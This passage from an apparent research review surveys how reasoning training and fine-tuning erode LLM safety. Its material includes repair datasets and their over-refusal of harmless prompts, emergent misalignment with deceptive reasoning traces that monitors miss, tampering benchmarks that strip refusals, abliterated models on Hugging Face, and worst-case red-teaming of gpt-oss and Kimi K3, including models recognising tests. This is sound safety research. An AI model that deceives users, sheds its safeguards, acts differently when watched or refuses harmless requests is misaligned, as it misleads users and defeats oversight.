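DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it removed only half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain raised harmful answers slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, and lowered science accuracy by 8 points.

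Jiang and colleagues had found no loss of programming ability when they trained the 7B R1 student on the whole of SafeChain. The results may differ because more than half of the prompts in the full dataset are harmless, whereas Huang and colleagues used only harmful ones. Five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts give a model no practice at solving problems. Such practice could also be why SAFE-s1.1-7B kept its reasoning scores, since its 50 safety examples were spread among 1,000 reasoning problems.

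*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original study, attributes much of the loss in reasoning accuracy to how unfamiliar the training text is to the model. The researchers had s1.1-7B restate existing safety traces and answers in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. They used the original text if a restatement ran too long or turned into commentary on the task. The third dataset in the table, R1-ACT, has 959 examples whose traces explicitly assess whether the request is harmful. Before this safety training, the model's reasoning accuracy averaged 57.8%, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

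| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated | Safe, original text | Safe, restated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the data recovered about 77% of the lost reasoning accuracy for DirectRefusal and 58% for R1-ACT, but only 20% for STAR-1. It recovered about 61% for DirectRefusal with s1.1-32B.

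It is less clear that unfamiliar text causes the damage. DirectRefusal's traces are all identical, so restating them also makes them more varied and perhaps longer, and either change could help. Xie and colleagues also show that models whose outputs drift further from the original model's lose more accuracy. But they measured drift by comparing answers to mathematics problems, and a model that starts getting those problems wrong will give answers less like the original's.

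Lee and colleagues found separate evidence that fits the same explanation. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data written by DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which is similar in size. But that student is also a weaker reasoner, so Qwen3 could have copied its worse reasoning as well as its unfamiliar style.

### Over-refusal after the repair

Xie and colleagues also found that s1.1-7B needed very few examples to start refusing again. They trained it on ten examples from each dataset and compared the results with those from the full datasets.

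| Safety data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts not refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten STAR-1 examples made the model about as safe as 1,000 did, but the model trained on ten refused 70% of the harmless prompts. Much of this apparent recovery is therefore indiscriminate refusal. R1-ACT's ten examples all contained harmful requests, while the full set also includes examples of the model judging a request harmless and answering it. This probably explains why the full set caused much less over-refusal.

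Ri and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, and that existing defences mostly make models refuse more often, whether or not a request is harmful. They tested six training methods on the same prompts they had used to compare models with and without reasoning. One of the methods, RAPO, rewards a model for matching the depth of its safety reasoning to the risk of the request. The last column below is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A method that only makes a model more cautious should do little to widen this gap.

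| Model and repair | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 13.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 points |
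| gpt-oss-20b, ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 28.9 points |

The objection holds almost exactly for ThinkSafe on gpt-oss-20b, where refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by about the same amount. It is too strong for Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe and RAPO considerably widened the gap between the two refusal rates, although part of the change is arithmetic, since a model that refuses almost nothing can't have a large gap. But few operators would accept a model that refuses more than a third of these harmless requests.

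Lee and colleagues report only 1.2% over-refusal for the same combination of ThinkSafe and Qwen3-8B, because they tested it on XSTest. The harmless prompts that Ri and colleagues used seem harder, since even the unrepaired model refused 6.0% of them, compared with 0.4% of XSTest's. A repair can therefore add almost no over-refusal on XSTest and still make the model refuse many harmless requests that look more suspicious.

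Training on STAR-1 made gpt-oss-20b answer harmful requests far more often, as training on SafeChain did with Qwen3-8B. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to reason about OpenAI's safety policy, and safety traces from another model may have disrupted that. So safety data can make an already fairly safe model less safe, and developers need to test the model before and after this training, even if every example is good.

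Ri and colleagues also tried three methods that insert safety reminders into the trace as the model writes it, without changing the weights. The most effective one on Qwen3-8B cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 86.9% to 68.2% but raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests refused, from 6.0% to 13.5%. On Phi-4-Reasoning, all three raised over-refusal from 38.5% to above 70%. In most cases, the reminders made the models switch less often between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, so the traces didn't become more deliberative.

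### Whether the safety was erased or suppressed

Fast recovery suggests that reasoning training suppresses refusals without erasing the model's knowledge of harm. Ten examples can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so it must already have some of that knowledge. ThinkSafe supports this, since a single instruction is enough to draw out safe reasoning before any repair. So does the earlier finding that classifiers can still separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations of models that have stopped refusing.

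The evidence is weaker than it first looks. A model that refuses nearly everything will refuse harmful requests without distinguishing them from harmless ones, and the ten-example models refused 48% to 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Fast learning also doesn't require earlier safety training. DeepSeek's 8B Llama student started as a pretrained base model with no safety training, yet 1,000 STAR-1 examples cut its harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 3.5%. It may have learned about harm from its pretraining text, or learned to refuse some requests during distillation.

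A better test would give the same ten examples to two reasoning models, one built from a chat model and the other from the chat model's pretrained base. If the first learned to refuse harmful requests faster while still answering harmless ones, its old safety training had probably survived in some form. If both learned equally fast, quick recovery would be weak evidence of what reasoning training had done to the old refusals.

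It is also unclear how long a repair lasts. None of the results above come from a repaired model that someone then fine-tuned again, and Yong and Bach leave resistance to later fine-tuning for future work. A simple check would be to train SAFE-s1.1-7B on another 1,000 harmless reasoning problems and repeat the safety tests. The closest evidence is from Olmo 3's Instruct branch, whose rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% after its developer's later training stages.

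## Fine-tuning by third parties, accidental and deliberate

Fine-tuning an open-weight model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, barely change them, or make the model refuse more. Deliberate attempts to remove refusals weaken them much more reliably. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and every model became highly compliant with harmful requests under at least one of them. It is much less clear whether reasoning models lose their safety faster than chat models.

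### Ordinary task training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Chat models trained on ordinary instruction data became more willing to answer harmful requests. Yong and Bach cite this as the non-reasoning precedent for their own work on reasoning data. They attribute the effect to catastrophic forgetting, but Cao and colleagues' later probe experiments are evidence against that explanation.

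In these experiments, the researchers chose the data and did the training themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. They began with about 2,700 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that were tagged as derivatives of four small open-weight models. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model score how well each one was documented, and picked a varied set by hand from the highest-scoring ones. Their main results compare derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with the official chat version of each on 15 benchmarks.

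The table shows the Llama results in percentage points. The safety score is the average across five sets of harmful prompts, some of them disguised. Because Han and Takahashi also tested Llama's pretrained base, the table can include the retained fraction, which is the share of the official chat model's safety improvement over that base that each derivative keeps.

| Llama-3.2-1B derivative | Safety lost | Retained fraction | Increase in over-refusal | General ability lost |
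|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained base, for comparison | 17.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | 0.68 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 0.83 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | 0.89 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Five of the seven derivatives kept more than 80% of the safety improvement, and one of those was safer than the official chat model. All seven lost some general ability, and most lost more ability than safety.

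Aegis-SFT-DPO is the exception, with a retained fraction of only 0.19. Its results resemble those of the pretrained base, including on a separate set of cybersecurity tests, where it lost 29.9 points and the base lost 34.5. Its maker may have started from the pretrained base, in which case it never had the chat model's safety training.

The pretrained base also affects the published averages, because Han and Takahashi count it as one of eight Llama "fine-tunes". They report average losses of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 points on the cybersecurity tests. Without the base, the losses fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

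The four Qwen derivatives instead refused many more harmless requests. Their safety scores rose by 0.7 points on average, but over-refusal rose by 20.1 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for example, gained 18.5 points on safety and got 29.7 points worse on over-refusal, so it may have become less willing or less able to answer requests of any kind. Of the four, only Sushi-Coder became much less safe, losing 13.5 points.

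We can't estimate from these numbers what share of all published fine-tunes are less safe than the original. Han and Takahashi say their selection favours well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most. They also chose to include some models that people had deliberately made unsafe, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. With only 11 derivatives, a single unusual model can change an average by several points.

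A company that wants to use someone else's fine-tune can't rely on its label either. The model called "Abliterated", a common term for a model whose refusals someone has removed, lost only 1.9 points of safety, while Sushi-Coder lost seven times as much. Han and Takahashi also looked for a warning sign inside the models by comparing the direction in each model's activations that separates refusing from complying with the same direction in the official chat model. The size of the shift varied widely, but it only weakly predicted how much worse the model had become overall. Sushi-Coder's direction stayed close to the original's despite its larger loss of safety, so testing a model's behaviour is still the only dependable check.

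Han and Takahashi also offer a repair, a small weight change computed from the official chat model that can be added to any derivative of the same model without further training. On the Llama group, it raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On the Qwen group, it also improved safety, but over-refusal and general ability worsened more. The test prompts were not used to compute the change but came from the same benchmarks as those that were, so the repair might work less well on other prompts.

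Hossain and colleagues give a more pessimistic picture of harmless fine-tuning because they looked for the worst case. For each model and each kind of training, they tried 40 configurations and reported the one that made the model most harmful while preserving most of its general ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's StrongREJECT score, averaged over two kinds of harmless training, was 0.35 out of 1. Someone who trains a model once, with no interest in its refusals, will usually do less damage than the worst of 40 attempts. Still, the result shows that training on harmless data can do a lot of damage, and the person doing the training may never run a safety test that would reveal it.

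### Narrow harmful data and emergent misalignment

Training data that is harmful only in a narrow way can change a model's behavior broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When later asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or said that AI should rule over humans. This broad change didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the models seem to have learned something more general from the apparent intent behind the code.

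Emergent misalignment is a different failure from losing refusals. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them. An emergently misaligned model may mislead innocent users, so a refusal benchmark, which tests whether the model helps malicious ones, could miss most of the problem.

The effect also depends on the data. A methods note published with *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same approach produced no emergent misalignment in a Qwen coding model when used with another of the original datasets, a set of numbers with sinister associations. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition matters because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it produces alarming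 nonsense.

Chua and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Thought Crime* (2025). They fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful behaviour with thinking off, then evaluated them with thinking on. Reasoning before answering did not prevent the models from being broadly misaligned. Some of the reasoning traces contained open plans to deceive the user. Others contained innocent-sounding arguments that dangerous advice was safe, and automated monitors often missed these.

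Those innocent-sounding reasons resemble self-jailbreaking, but in many of Chua and colleagues' cases the user asked an ordinary question and the model introduced the harm. A sensible-looking trace from a downloaded, fine-tuned reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the answer that follows is safe.

### Deliberate refusal removal

Within two weeks of R1's release, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the deliberate removal of safety training from a reasoning model. They fine-tuned DeepSeek's 70B distilled Llama model and three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were the strongest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune through their own services. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly every StrongREJECT request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored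 above 80% and rarely refused.

The models did not consistently refuse any type of request. Across more than 30 variants of the training, they answered even the most frequently refused request seven times.

Murphy and colleagues found almost no harm in DeepSeek's model before fine-tuning, but Jiang and colleagues found unsafe content in 44.7% of the same model's responses to StrongREJECT prompts. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning trace together with the answer, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The choice of judge may also matter. The high score after fine-tuning is therefore more reliable than the size of the increase.

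The three closed models show that keeping the weights private doesn't protect a model if customers can fine-tune it without effective checks. But the company running a closed model still has options that the developer of a downloaded model lacks, such as filtering its outputs. Murphy and colleagues say a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used, though more sophisticated attacks might get past it.

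They therefore recommend that developers assess a model as if its refusals didn't exist, by testing what it can do before safety training as well as after, and by trying fine-tuning attacks themselves.

### Whether the altered model still works

A model that agrees to everything isn't very dangerous if fine-tuning has also badly damaged its abilities. Murphy and colleagues read the responses from what looked like their most successful attack, a version of the 70B model with a harmfulness score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%, and found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and gave much worse answers. They instead reported a lower-scoring version that typically gave detailed answers and sometimes still reasoned.

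TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, counts an altered model only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so its altered versions had to score at least about 53%. Under one kind of training, the version that looked most harmful scored only 18%, so including it would have made the results misleading.

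Even with the check, the worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without a special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. They averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious methods, so an attacker wouldn't need to find the most effective one.

Larger models weren't harder to alter in the few cases that Hossain and colleagues tried. After the same type of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8B counterpart 0.83. Part of the difference may be due to the larger models' better answers, which also raise the score.

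The scores probably slightly overstate how well the attacks worked. Hossain and colleagues used the StrongREJECT score both to choose the best of 40 attempts and to report the result, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. This can't explain a rise from near zero to 0.85, but it could account for differences of a few hundredths.

MMLU-Pro is also an indirect measure of whether a model is useful for causing harm. When a model lost at least a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, in 79% to 89% of cases it also lost at least a tenth on tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and instruction-following. None of these tests measures whether the model can help with a difficult harmful task. MMLU-Pro has a further limitation for reasoning models, which could do reasonably well on multiple-choice questions after losing the long reasoning they need for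 harder problems.

### Whether safety training makes removal harder

Hossain and colleagues found that safety-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes resisted malicious tampering better than their pretrained bases, which had no safety training, but that Llama 3 models did not. After tampering, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base, and other sizes showed a similar pattern. The Llama 3 chat models ended up slightly more harmful than their bases.

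The StrongREJECT score reflects both refusals and answer quality, and looking at them separately helps explain this. After tampering, the Llama chat models refused about as often as their bases but gave better answers to harmful requests. The Qwen3 chat models refused somewhat more often than their bases and gave worse answers. Some resistance from Qwen3's post-training may therefore have survived the tampering, but refusals account for only part of the lower score, and the worst-case scores of 0.85 and 0.89 are close.

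Five of the 21 models Hossain and colleagues tested were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering. The version made with a method called CRL was less harmful than the undefended model after harmless fine-tuning, at 0.26 compared with 0.35, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

A second method, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the requested answer format accounted for 8 points of the drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

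Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to each of three 8B models, making another 21 defended models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On the two Llama models, two of the defences cut MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack. With tuned settings, one called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the model still scored at least 0.82 under every configuration tested. A defence like this might therefore protect against careless fine-tuning, or data with a little harmful material mixed in, without stopping someone determined to remove the refusals.

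### Whether reasoning models lose safety faster

In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) gave a reasoning model (DeepSeek's 8B distilled Llama) and a chat model (Mistral-7B) the same harmful fine-tuning and tested both on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek's 8B distilled Llama | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 78% |

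The reasoning model started with fewer unsafe responses than Mistral and ended with more, at 96% compared with 78%. This gap isn't clear evidence that reasoning models are more fragile, because it reflects how well the models could answer as well as how willing they were. Xu and colleagues say Mistral's rate stopped at 78% mainly because it often misunderstood complex requests and gave answers of little relevance, so most of the remaining 22% of its responses don't seem to have been refusals.

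The unsafe rate before fine-tuning is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues measured 2% for DeepSeek's model, but Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found rates above 50% for the same model on StrongREJECT. Xu and colleagues used other prompts, read every response themselves after their automated judge missed many harmful ones, and discarded responses in which the model hadn't understood the question. The trace in their example of a refusal also contains some harmful content, which a stricter rule would have counted as unsafe. If the true starting rate was nearer 50%, the model had much less safety to lose than the table suggests.

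The two models also come from different families. DeepSeek's student started from a pretrained base, while the Mistral model had already gone through post-training. Any of these differences could affect how quickly refusals disappear.

The reasoning traces are more informative than the rates. Before the fine-tuning, DeepSeek's model often recognised a harmful request early in its trace, or began to engage with it and then changed course. Afterwards it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later reasoning overrode the concern. In some traces the model took on a professional role, such as biomedical researcher, and reasoned as an expert would. It also answered some requests that the fine-tuned Mistral model had rejected, breaking them into parts and working out detailed answers. Reasoning seems to have made the altered model more useful to an attacker, which is a separate issue from how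 easily fine-tuning removed its refusals.

Reasoning models did not appear more fragile in two other comparisons. DeepSeek's 70B model and the three closed models in FAR.AI's test all ended above 80%, but Murphy and colleagues trained them on different mixes of data. After one type of harmful fine-tuning in TamperBench, Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers, scored 0.81 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.83. Hossain and colleagues didn't design that comparison to test reasoning, and the two models differ in many other ways.

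All of these studies also measure safety only after enough training to remove nearly all of it. One model could lose 90% of its safety improvement within 10 training steps and another only after 200, but both would have almost none left by a test at 500 steps. Researchers need to measure safety at several points during training to tell which model loses it faster.

The Olmo 3 models would suit such a test. The 7B Think and Instruct versions share a pretrained base, and their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench are fairly close, at 7.6% and 3.9%. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same harmless data and measure refusals at regular intervals, running Think with its normal trace and with an empty one. If Think's refusals fell faster than Instruct's only when it wrote a trace, its reasoning would be the source of the extra fragility. If they fell faster either way, the cause would more likely be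 in its weights. The two versions had different post-training, so they aren't perfectly matched, but they are much closer than DeepSeek's Llama student and Mistral.

### How common altered models are

People have published thousands of models with their safeguards removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. They include versions of large, recent models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1.

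The count is a rough guide to how many different altered models exist. It counts uploads, and one developer may upload several. It also relies on uploaders' own tags, and the "Abliterated" Llama model in Han and Takahashi's study shows that a tagged model can be almost as safe as the original on some tests. But the count misses altered models that people left untagged or never published.

Claims about how well the removal worked often come from the uploaders too. One uploader reports that its altered GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Without knowing the prompts, the judge and the original model's refusal rate on the same test, readers can tell little from this figure about how much the alteration changed the model's behavior.

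Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A general-purpose model without refusals doesn't clearly fall under that ban, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those things. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still on the site in November, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the GLM-5.3 version.

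People who make or study these models disagree about whether the site should host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news article (何, 2026), reports that Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. But he argues that a determined criminal removing the safeguards alone is different from a site hosting the models for everyone, which gives them to people who couldn't or wouldn't do that work. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. None of them offers figures on who downloads the models.

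### From publication to harm

An upload to Hugging Face causes harm only if someone downloads the model, uses it for something harmful, and gets further than they would have otherwise. The figure of 6,500 covers only the first part of that chain.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report capability tests by Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. They conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own and that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. According to Stokel-Walker's account of the same research, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request.

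An attacker may not need the altered version, though. In simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts, and in some tests every time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Removing refusals from a model this easy to bypass saves the attacker some effort but adds little to what they can do. It would matter more for a model whose refusals are hard to bypass.

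Evidence of actual harm is thinner and concerns open-weight models in general. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Nathan Lambert's earlier argument that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, despite predictions of severe damage. By 30 October, when Lambert wrote the new article, a wave of critical software vulnerabilities had come to light and several serious hacks had made the news. Lambert was less comfortable calling the situation "fine" but largely kept to the earlier view, expecting a period of expensive repairs rather than a collapse of public infrastructure.

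A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and the ones they fix may never hurt anyone. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors who use Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. To learn how much altered models add to the danger, investigators would need to know which model an attacker used, whether someone had removed its refusals, and whether the original would have refused the same requests.

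## Red-team tests of open releases

Testers can check an open-weight model before release in two ways. They can send it harmful requests and count the refusals, which shows how it will treat an ordinary user. They can also remove the refusals themselves, on the assumption that someone else will, and measure what the altered model can do in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking.

The two tests can give very different results for the same model, and a refusal test alone would have made gpt-oss-120b look safe. OpenAI asked the model written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but a near-final copy that OpenAI had trained further scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

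Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report this experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that the developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had used how often the models refused unsafe prompts to estimate possible harm. FAR.AI's test and TamperBench showed that fine-tuning can remove refusals, while OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its model would be once its refusals were removed.

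### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first made a version that refused almost no unsafe prompts, and found that this kind of training could preserve scores on general tests such as GPQA. To increase ability, they then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve cybersecurity capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

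The table compares the biology version with three other open models of the time: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Human expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---:|---|
| Written answers on threat creation | 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
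| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Not given | Clearly ahead of all three |

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions but did worse on the other three tests. It also did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though some of its training data targeted that skill.

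On four external biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. The paper's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own biology tests better than SecureBio's.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, failed on all five unless it received hints.

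Most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the original gpt-oss never refused the test tasks. Its failures usually had more general causes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

The experiment also showed that reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining had no substantial effect on its biology results, although a heavier filter might have. Besides filtering out hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

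### The decision to release

Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because the model might offer slightly more biological capability than existing open models but didn't substantially advance the frontier.

Gpt-oss's lead over the other open models may be partly due to the extra training and tools the testers gave it, since they tested the others mostly as released. However, an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than these tests did. The training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody used more pretraining to restore the biology text that had been filtered out.

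Existing open models may be the wrong baseline, because small increases in capability can add up. If ten developers in turn each released a model 3 points more capable than the last on some dangerous task, each could call its own contribution small, yet the best available model would have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

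### What has overtaken the comparison

Newer open models outscored gpt-oss on several tests within months. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the results alongside those of other models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
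|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVE-Bench, cybersecurity | 42.2 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 49.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 42.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 71.2 | 83.8 | 86.9 |

gpt-oss still led Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench. By July 2026, however, open models could do things in cybersecurity that neither gpt-oss nor o3 had managed in OpenAI's tests. Kimi K3, released that month, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end in one of ten attempts. OpenAI's simulated networks were different ones, so the results don't give an exact measure of progress, but the change from no unaided successes is large.

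OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, but it provides little evidence about the danger of removing refusals from later models. The biology comparison is harder to update because CAISI's evaluation doesn't test whether models help with biological threats.

### Kimi K3 before anyone altered it

The simulated attack was part of a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested the model through a hosted service and published preliminary results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the weights have since come out.

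The network had about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes also tested whether models could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
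| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on the Chrome tasks | 32% | 24% | – |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance over GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open model in June, but it was well short of the best closed models. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

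Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the unmodified model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests. As with GLM-5.3, removing its refusals might therefore make little difference for this kind of work. The institutes don't report how often Kimi K3 refuses other harmful requests, such as questions about weapons, so the result doesn't show that it lacks safety training in general.

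The institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers use the models with the safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not how easily a member of the public could misuse each one.

Testing through a hosted service can make a model look safer than it is, because the host may add filters that a downloaded copy won't have. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, warns that some of its refusal results for Kimi K3 partly reflect the provider's behaviour. It also found that the model almost always showed signs of recognising the test. A model that recognises tests might behave differently elsewhere, so a high refusal rate in an audit may not hold in ordinary use.

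### What refusal scores still show

Tests that use plain harmful requests no longer distinguish leading models from one another. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Inkling, with eight others on StrongREJECT and on FORTRESS, which has adversarial prompts and a separate set of benign ones. The table shows six of the nine models, and higher scores are better.

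| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
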